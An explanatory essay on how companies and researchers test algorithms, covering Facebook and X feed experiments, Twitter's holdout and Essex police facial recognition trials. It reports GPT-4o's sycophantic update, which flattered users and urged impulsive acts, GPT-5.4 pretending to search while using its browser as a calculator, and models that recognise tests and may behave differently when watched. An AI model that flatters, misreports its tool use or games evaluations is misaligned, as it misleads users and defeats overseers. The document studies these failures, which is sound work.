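*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook valued an angry reaction at five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in early 2020 and nothing from September 2020. An employee had warned that favouring controversial posts might encourage spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, but managers rejected a proposal to reduce the reaction's weight worldwide.

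After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. The earlier weight had therefore exposed users to more of this content for no apparent gain in activity. Facebook could probably have learned this in 2017 by testing a zero weight and measuring misinformation as well as clicks.

Reason (2021) objects that the "love" reaction had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it about 25 times as often. Usage figures partly support this objection. Each week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction, "angry" supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons, so it cannot have changed the average feed much. But angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, which were disproportionately harmful. Comments,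 worth up to 30 points each, probably did more than the emoji to spread divisive posts. Facebook also changed other weights in September 2020 and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement.

Even when a test shows that a change reduces harm, the company may decide not to launch it. In 2020 Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Early tests had shown that reducing the boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change. Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader version, but according to the team leader's memo, he said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Under that rule, Facebook could reject a change that greatly reduced misinformation because it also reduced comments, which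 counted toward MSI (meaningful social interactions).

### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter began to personalise its main feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the old reverse-chronological feed. Four years later, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to find out which politicians the algorithm favoured (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2021). Someone could have studied this during the original launch, but if Twitter had then moved everyone to the new feed, no comparison group would have remained for later questions or later versions of the algorithm.

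The researchers compared the holdout with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. For any set of tweets, they calculated

amplification = (share of the personalised group who saw them / share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

The study measured how much the personalised feed amplified tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. An amplification of 100% means the feed doubled the audience. In six countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany there was no significant difference. The gap was largest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

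When the researchers compared individual politicians, party made no significant difference to amplification. Parties can still differ as groups because their politicians share audiences. Suppose two members of a party each reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and the personalised feed doubles each one's audience to 200. If both reach the same 200 people, the party's amplification is 100%. If their audiences no longer overlap, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%, although each politician's amplification is still 100%. The party figures therefore don't show that the algorithm gave the average right-wing politician a larger boost.

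People in the holdout still saw tweets shared by users with personalised feeds, which the researchers expect made the measured differences too small. Twitter also kept changing the algorithm, partly in response to the holdout. Both groups read the same politicians, so if politicians wrote differently because of personalisation, the comparison would not show it, just as Facebook's tests missed how publishers responded.

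A chronological baseline can also expose people to harmful content. Another study of the same holdout, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that slightly abusive tweets were about 8% more common among the posts its members saw, though members also saw 38% fewer posts a day. Whether the personalised feed looks better or worse depends on which of these outcomes researchers measure.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

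In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

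The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests also included thumbs ratings among their metrics. A model that has learned to get approving ratings should do well on such a test whether it helps users or flatters them, so the test was a poor check on that change.

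OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any earlier, because the A/B test had already given the update to a small group and produced only positive results.

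Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. The promise to block launches is the most important because the company overruled a warning in April. But it will be hard to keep if testers can offer only a vague feeling, which will sometimes be wrong. When testers report such a feeling, someone could read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test before the company decides.

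### When harm raises the metric

Facebook and OpenAI both used a proxy metric that rose partly because of the harm, since arguments produce comments and flattery produces thumbs-up ratings. Measuring the metric more precisely would only have strengthened the case for launching.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a change moves the metric by *b* + *h*, where *b* comes from giving people something they value and *h* comes from provoking or flattering them. The test shows only the sum. If *b* and *h* vary independently among the proposed changes, with normal distributions centred on zero, then among changes that raise the metric by *m*, the average part due to *h* is

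*m* × σ*ₕ*² / (σ*_b*² + σ*ₕ*²)

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely that part varies. If the two vary equally, half the average gain comes from provocation or flattery. If *h* varies a third as much as *b*, that share falls to a tenth. A company that tests thousands of ideas and launches the winners will therefore end up with some harmful ones. Training a model directly on ratings can make this worse, because training searches for new ways to raise them.

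The obvious remedy is to add a metric that falls when the harm rises, such as survey ratings of whether a post was worth people's time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts. Few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Broader effects, such as those on well-being or political polarisation, are seldom large enough to measure in an ordinary experiment.

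### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has since developed a way to see how a new model handles ordinary conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way. This is a closed test because no user sees the new answers, although the conversations come from real use.

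OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The typical forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

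The replays were much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. They were more useful for behaviours that changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

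A model is also less likely to recognise real conversations as a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass a conventional evaluation and then misbehave in use. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results when it checks whether they behave as their developers intend. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

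Developers also check whether models say they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, says this on safety tests and on real prompts, but cautions that a model may recognize a test without saying so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute use real coding sessions by the institute's own staff to investigate what makes a model suspect a test. They separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by artificial surroundings. If a task looks like a test even in real use, a model's suspicion of it distorts the comparison between tests and real use less.

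Replays are harder for agents, which are models that edit files or send requests over a network, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate those systems' responses. When the simulator had only the basic set-up, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

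Replaying conversations is likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Each replay also covers a single answer, so the method cannot show how a person changes over weeks of talking to a flattering chatbot. It would probably have produced many flattering answers from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but a grader would have had to look for flattery to identify the problem.

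Outsiders can use the method without OpenAI's private data, but less accurately. When the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimates were still accurate enough to tell common failures from uncommon ones.

### The case for A/B testing

Without A/B tests, companies would release many of the same changes and know less about their effects. Facebook had strong commercial reasons to change its feed in 2018, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of each change with those of news events, holidays and everything else that affects how people use a product.

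Short tests are also fairly reliable for the metrics they track. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the two-week decision matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. This is good evidence that early results are not mostly due to novelty. It doesn't show that the metric is a good proxy, because a metric that rewards outrage can do so just as consistently after two months.

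A/B tests can measure harm if a company chooses to include it in the metrics. An internal Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test of three ways to slow the spread of reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. The test assigned 3% of users to the new versions and 1% to a control group, and measured inflammatory content and misinformation as well as meaningful social interactions (MSI) and visits. Facebook could therefore have run a better test of its 2018 ranking, at least for harms that did not depend on publishers changing their posts.

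One objection to precise testing is that it makes a bad metric more dangerous, since a company that can measure comments well can also select for them more effectively. That is a reason to require a measure of harm in every launch decision, to let outsiders see the results, and to keep a long holdout, which is a small burden when 1% of users is enough. The public learned about Facebook's tests because Haugen took the documents with her, and about Twitter's holdout because the company chose to publish.

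## Independent experiments on social media feeds

Companies' A/B tests seldom measure political opinions, so academics who want to know whether a feed algorithm changes those opinions need their own way to alter the feed. They can ask the company to do it, pay users to change a setting, or have users install software that rearranges the feed on their own computers.

Four teams studied consenting American adults and assigned them to social media feeds at random. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to switch feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization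 via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues extended that technique to three platforms (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

| Experiment | Who changed the feed | What the researchers compared | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Meta | A chronological feed and the default algorithm | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months in 2020 |
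| Gauthier and colleagues | The users, through X's settings | A chronological feed and X's algorithm | 4,965 | Seven weeks in 2023 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | A browser extension | X's normal feed and versions with fewer or more hostile political posts | 1,256 | Ten days in 2024 |
| Stray and colleagues | A browser extension | Normal feeds and five new algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | Six months in 2024–25 |

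### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In August 2020, Meta recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, which included the presidential election, it gave some of them a feed with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the algorithmic feed. The sample sizes in the table come from Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

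People with the chronological feed spent 21% less time on Facebook (Eckles, 2023, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*). The share of Facebook content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Yet after three months the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in positions on issues, political participation or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

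This is good evidence against a large effect over three months, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Eckles, a former Facebook employee, reports standard errors of at least 0.01 standard deviations for the survey results, so each 95% confidence interval extends at least 0.02 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Eckles had predicted effects no larger than that, and so expected them to be hard to detect.

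Two related Meta experiments also found no measurable change in polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, judged the research rigorous. But he said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

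### Emergency measures during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the default feed in Guess and colleagues' experiment was not Facebook's usual one (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024). To limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period starting on 3 November, when the measures could have had an effect.

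Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the share under the usual algorithm would have been about 32% lower than in the chronological feed. Even if the measures had applied throughout the experiment, the difference would have been 22%. The usual algorithm probably did reduce untrustworthy content, but by less than 40.9%. These figures are only approximate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

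The emergency measures also make the result on attitudes harder to interpret. If they made the default feed less polarizing, leaving it reduced people's exposure to polarizing content by less than it would have in an ordinary month. Nobody outside Meta can estimate the size of this effect, because the company has not disclosed when most of the measures began or what each one did.

Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both sides said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. An editor at *Science* said no correction was warranted. Even if Meta was open with the researchers, readers of the paper had no way of knowing that the algorithm had changed.

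Guess and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their methods in advance, but platforms make no such commitment about their algorithms. Working without the company does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their experiment without their knowledge.

### X in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help because the site already let people choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". They recruited active users through the polling firm YouGov. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid $2.50 to those who stayed on it until they completed the final survey.

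This produced two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among people who started with the chronological feed, and of switching it off among those who started with the algorithm. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people assigned to switch feeds and those assigned to keep theirs.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
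|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch measurably changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The X and Meta results therefore agree on affective polarization, which both teams measured.

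The estimated effect of switching the algorithm off is fairly precise. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, and the reported significance level implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. An equal and opposite effect would have been −0.12, far outside that interval.

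The size of the effect of switching the algorithm on is much less certain. The estimate is based on 1,206 people, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher in Madrid, points out that X's algorithm has kept changing since 2023, so the effect could be different today.

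Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 20% more common, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Even for Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one.

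Arguments between users may be part of the reason. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes later research which found that X promotes posts that conflict with users' values, especially to left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm then shows them more. The study examined what X shows people, so it cannot establish how those posts affect users' opinions. In the 2023 experiment, Democrats' opinions barely changed.

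### Why switching off does not undo switching on

People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the researchers examined every participant's chronological feed, whether or not the person had been using it. Posts from conservative accounts made up about 24% of the chronological feeds of people assigned to switch to the algorithm, compared with 15% for those assigned to stay with the chronological feed. If the first group had switched back, they would still have seen much of what they had found through the algorithm.

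Among people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off did not measurably change which accounts they followed. Their opinions may have stayed the same because they were still reading many of the same people. They may also have kept opinions they had formed earlier, which can last without daily exposure to posts.

This could explain Meta's results too. Its experiment removed the algorithm for people who had already been using it and may have chosen some of their groups and pages because of it. The experiment measured the effect of three months without the algorithm but not the effects it had already had, so both results can be right.

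The asymmetry has other possible explanations. The people who started with X's chronological feed had chosen it, since the algorithmic feed was the default. They were older and better educated than the others and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but people who reject a default may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

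The two companies' algorithms also differed in how much political content they showed. Facebook's showed people less than the chronological feed did in 2020, while X's showed them more in 2023. Switching Facebook's algorithm on might therefore have had no political effect either. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the two sets of findings are complementary. In his view, X's algorithm promoted whatever political posts attracted attention, which happened to be conservative in that setting.

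Studies in which people quit a platform give some support to the explanation based on followed accounts, because quitting also cuts people off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, people who quit before the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Quitting removes family photos and local groups as well as political accounts, so these results cannot show that the accounts were the cause.

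Nobody in the 2023 experiment was assigned to switch the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence of its effect is inferred from two different groups. A more direct test would switch people to the algorithm for seven weeks and then randomly return half of them to the chronological feed. Some of that half would also agree to unfollow every account they had added during those weeks. If opinions moved back only among the people who unfollowed, the added accounts would be the likely reason the effect persists.

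### Reordering posts with a browser extension

Researchers can use a browser extension to test feeds that no platform offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) that the extension captures the posts the platform sends to the browser, changes their order or removes some, and can add items such as survey questions.

In the experiment on X, the extension sent the posts in each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight themes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It flagged any post that expressed at least four. The process delayed every participant's feed by about three seconds when it first opened, including the feeds that stayed the same.

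Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. For one group, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. A week later, their feelings towards the other party were 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. For another group, the extension inserted extra flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and feelings became 2.5 degrees colder. Surprisingly, this much smaller change in exposure had as large an effect, but both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees.

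Removing posts reduced polarization here, although switching off the algorithm had no measurable effect on it in the Meta and X experiments. One likely reason is that the extension demoted hostile posts even from accounts the person followed, while a chronological feed keeps those posts. The extension also targeted the content most likely to make people dislike the other party, whereas a chronological feed changes everything, including sports and family news.

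Piccardi and colleagues last measured opinions the day after the experiment ended, so they could not tell whether the effects lasted. They recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Stray and colleagues ran a longer and broader test, from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of their algorithms promoted constructive posts, such as those showing compassion or curiosity, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. A fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides, and a fifth added reliable news.

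Together, the five algorithms reduced the researchers' index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Individually, only the algorithm that added news and the one that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect. The sample was too small to show that these two were better than the other three.

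The effect is so small that an experiment with Meta's precision could easily have missed it. The contrast between "no effect" in 2020 and "an effect" in 2024 is therefore weaker than it sounds, even though the two teams tested different feeds. Some caution about the newer finding is also reasonable, because Stray and colleagues found significant effects on three of ten main outcomes, and the result for polarization met only the usual 5% standard. They found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or well-being.

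Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers suggest this may be because news can be depressing and the new posts displaced ones people valued. Average time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. The increase on X matters commercially because it suggests that a platform can make its feed less divisive without users spending less time on it.

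These extensions worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, but people who will keep such software for six months may be unusual. The extension also recorded the 196 million items that participants saw, so if a platform changed its algorithm halfway through, the researchers could look for the change in their own data.

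### Spillover between users

Facebook's tests of its 2018 ranking missed how publishers and political parties would respond once everyone had the new feed. The independent experiments have the same weakness, because each changed the feeds of only a few people. Suppose that a person's hostility to the other party is

*Y* = *a* + *bd* + *cp*

Here *a* is the starting level, *d* is 1 if the person has the new feed and 0 if not, and *p* is the share of all users who have it. The effect of a person's own feed is *b*, and *c* is the effect of what other people post once they have the new feed too. An experiment compares people with *d* = 1 and *d* = 0 on the same platform at the same time, so *p* is the same for both groups and *cp* cancels out. The experiment measures *b*, but launching the algorithm for everyone would have the effect *b* + *c*. More participants would make the estimate of *b*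 more precise but would not help estimate *c*.

In the Meta experiment, *p* was very small. The wider project studied the Facebook use of 208 million American adults, and about one in 9,000 of them took part in the experiment. If a politician had 100,000 readers, about 11 of them would have been in the experiment, and only some of those would have had the chronological feed. Volunteers with the chronological feed also still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and reshared. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues give this as one possible reason for their result.

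Some researchers think that *c* matters more than *b*. Munger, in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, argues that the largest effect of social media comes from the feedback audiences give to people who post, and that even the Meta experiment could not alter this. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, similarly argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that over time this changes the information available to everyone, including people whose own beliefs a feed would not alter.

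The same problem affects tests of how much people like a feed. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of an unnamed social media company, writing as squidgetx (2023), recalls an internal report that used an experiment to defend ranking. The company had turned ranking off for a small group for a few weeks, and those users spent less time on the site and engaged less. But they were reading posts from people who were still competing for attention in a ranked feed. If nobody had a ranked feed, people might post less often or write more for their friends, and the chronological feed could become more pleasant to read.

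Eckles suggests that people with the chronological feed logged in and posted less, received fewer likes as a result, and then logged in even less. If everyone had that feed, each person's friends would also post less, and use of Facebook might fall by more than the 21% the experiment found.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure such effects, but expect them to make the reduction in polarization larger. They reason that less polarized people share less polarizing posts, and that journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but the effects could also make the reduction smaller. Publishers might learn to write posts that a language model scores as compassionate or balanced but that readers find manipulative.

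To measure *c*, researchers would have to vary *p*. They could divide a platform into communities whose members mostly read one another, then give the new feed to nobody in some communities, half the members in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing people who kept the old feed across these communities would show how much other people's feeds affect them. The estimate would be less precise than in an ordinary experiment because there are far fewer communities than users, and popular accounts with readers in every community would blur the differences. Only the platform could run such a test at scale, which again raises the question of who sets the agenda.

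Some of Stray's colleagues are instead building open-source ranking software for Bluesky, a smaller network where users can choose their own feed algorithms, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If enough people in one community adopted such a feed, researchers could see whether its members began to write differently. They would have to account for the possibility that people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility are already less hostile than most.

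## Testing police facial recognition on city streets

Volunteers also provide the best evidence about live facial recognition, which police use to look for people in a crowd. Officers park a van with cameras on a busy street and load a watchlist of photographs of people who are wanted, missing or under court orders. Software finds each face in the video, compares it with every photograph on the list and gives the closest match a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system sends an alert. An operator compares the two pictures, and officers may then stop the person and check who they are.

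Raising the threshold prevents some false alerts but causes more misses. Two rates describe the trade-off:

recognition rate = watchlisted people flagged / watchlisted people who walk past

false-alert rate = other people flagged / other people who walk past

Police can estimate the false-alert rate from ordinary use, but not the recognition rate, because misses go unrecorded. To measure the recognition rate, researchers add volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and have the volunteers walk past the cameras a known number of times.

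### London's trials

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, commissioned an outside review of its early facial recognition trials. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) verified only eight of 42 matches as correct, findings the force attacked. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the matches came from six trials in Soho, Romford and a Stratford shopping centre.

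A system can be wrong in most of its alerts and still have a low false-alert rate, because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. Suppose 20,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the list. If the system recognises four of the five and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces 24 alerts, of which 20 are false. The false-alert rate is 0.1%, but 83% of the alerts are wrong. The first figure matters most to a passer-by, and the second to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

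Fussey and Murray also criticised the unclear line between research and policing. The force called the deployments trials, but officers stopped members of the public because of the alerts. The two need different designs. Researchers want volunteers on the watchlist and can record a doubtful alert without acting on it, while officers want real suspects and have seconds to decide whether to act. A trial designed for policing may lead to arrests without showing how many people the system missed. South Wales Police ran 69 "operational" trials between 2017 and 2020, but researchers at Cardiff University could not quantify any effect on preventing crime, according to Computer Weekly.

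### Essex's record in ordinary use

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight, at a threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. The force had done little testing of its own and relied on American test results provided by the supplier and a two-day trial in which police officers acted as subjects. The threshold recommended in an early fairness assessment came from tests of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

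The results in use looked excellent. By February 2025 Essex Police had made 383,356 match attempts in 38 deployments, with one false alert (Biometric Update, *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*). A year later, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reported totals of 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests. That is about one false alert per 650,000 faces, while the force's written procedure allows up to one per thousand (Essex Police, 2026).

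But the number of faces may be too high. The first 38 deployments averaged about 10,000 faces each, so the next 38 would have had to average about 58,000. Deployments in 2026 averaged 16,000. The vans may have gone to much busier places in 2025, or the software may have counted some people several times. The force's website gives a total of 108,000, which cannot be right because the first 38 deployments alone exceeded it.

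Essex Police also attribute all four false alerts to poor-quality watchlist photographs, but Jennings' descriptions only partly support this. One photograph was a thumbnail, and another was a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. A third was of "reasonable quality" and showed someone who looked much like the person stopped. The fourth was a large image of a missing child, taken in profile, and the match scored 75, high enough to trigger an alert at any threshold the force was considering.

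The first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, led the force to investigate misses as well. The system scanned 39,401 faces that day and sent five alerts, four of them correct. Staff replayed the video with the threshold lowered to 40 and got alerts for four more people, who appeared to be on the watchlist. If they were, the live system had found at most half of the wanted people who passed, since others may have scored below 40. Staff could not confirm the four identities, and a threshold of 40 also causes more false alerts for lookalikes.

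### Why two volunteer studies disagreed

Essex Police commissioned two studies to measure recognition properly. For one, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had actors walk past the force's vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) ran the software on video from five police deployments in 2022, in which volunteers had mingled with the crowd. Like OpenAI's replays of old conversations, this second study was a closed test on material from real deployments.

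| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory (NPL) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Filming | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Recognition rate | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black volunteers compared with white | About 10 percentage points higher | 3 percentage points higher |
| Statistically significant difference by ethnicity | Yes | No |

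The threshold cannot explain the difference in recognition rates. Both studies reported results at a threshold of 55, and NPL's rate fell only from 94% to 83% when it raised the threshold from 45 to 63. Watchlist size is also an unlikely explanation, because adding strangers' photographs has little effect on a volunteer's score against their own photograph.

The conditions probably matter more. NPL used photographs taken on the same day as the video, in even light and against a plain background. Its volunteers walked past on bright summer days, with instructions not to look down at their phones. Even so, the recognition rate it measured ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The Cambridge volunteers walked past different cameras in winter. Corsight may also have changed its software between the two tests.

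Cambridge's figure is the better guide to what Essex's vans achieved in early 2025, because it came from those vans on an Essex street. The Southend replay, though uncertain, also suggests a rate of about half. NPL's study is more useful for comparing Corsight's software with the software used in London and South Wales, because NPL had tested that software on the same video. Neither study used a watchlist with police photographs several years old, which would probably lower the recognition rate.

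Essex's data ethics committee advised the force to ask both teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). A further experiment could help explain the difference. Volunteers could walk past the Essex vans while the software compares each of them with a same-day photograph and an old one. If the software recognised people well only from the new photographs, the force would know that the old ones were the problem.

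### Racial differences in hits and false alerts

In Chelmsford, the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black volunteers than those from other ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes Bland's concern that a Black offender passing the cameras is therefore more likely to be caught than a white one. The difference affects people on the watchlist, so it is not evidence that the system flags more innocent Black people.

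NPL's result does not rule out a difference in recognition between Black and white volunteers. The system recognised Black volunteers on 90.8% of their walks and white volunteers on 87.6%, and the 95% interval for the gap is about −1 to +7 percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to conditions on the day, because more Black volunteers attended when recognition was best.

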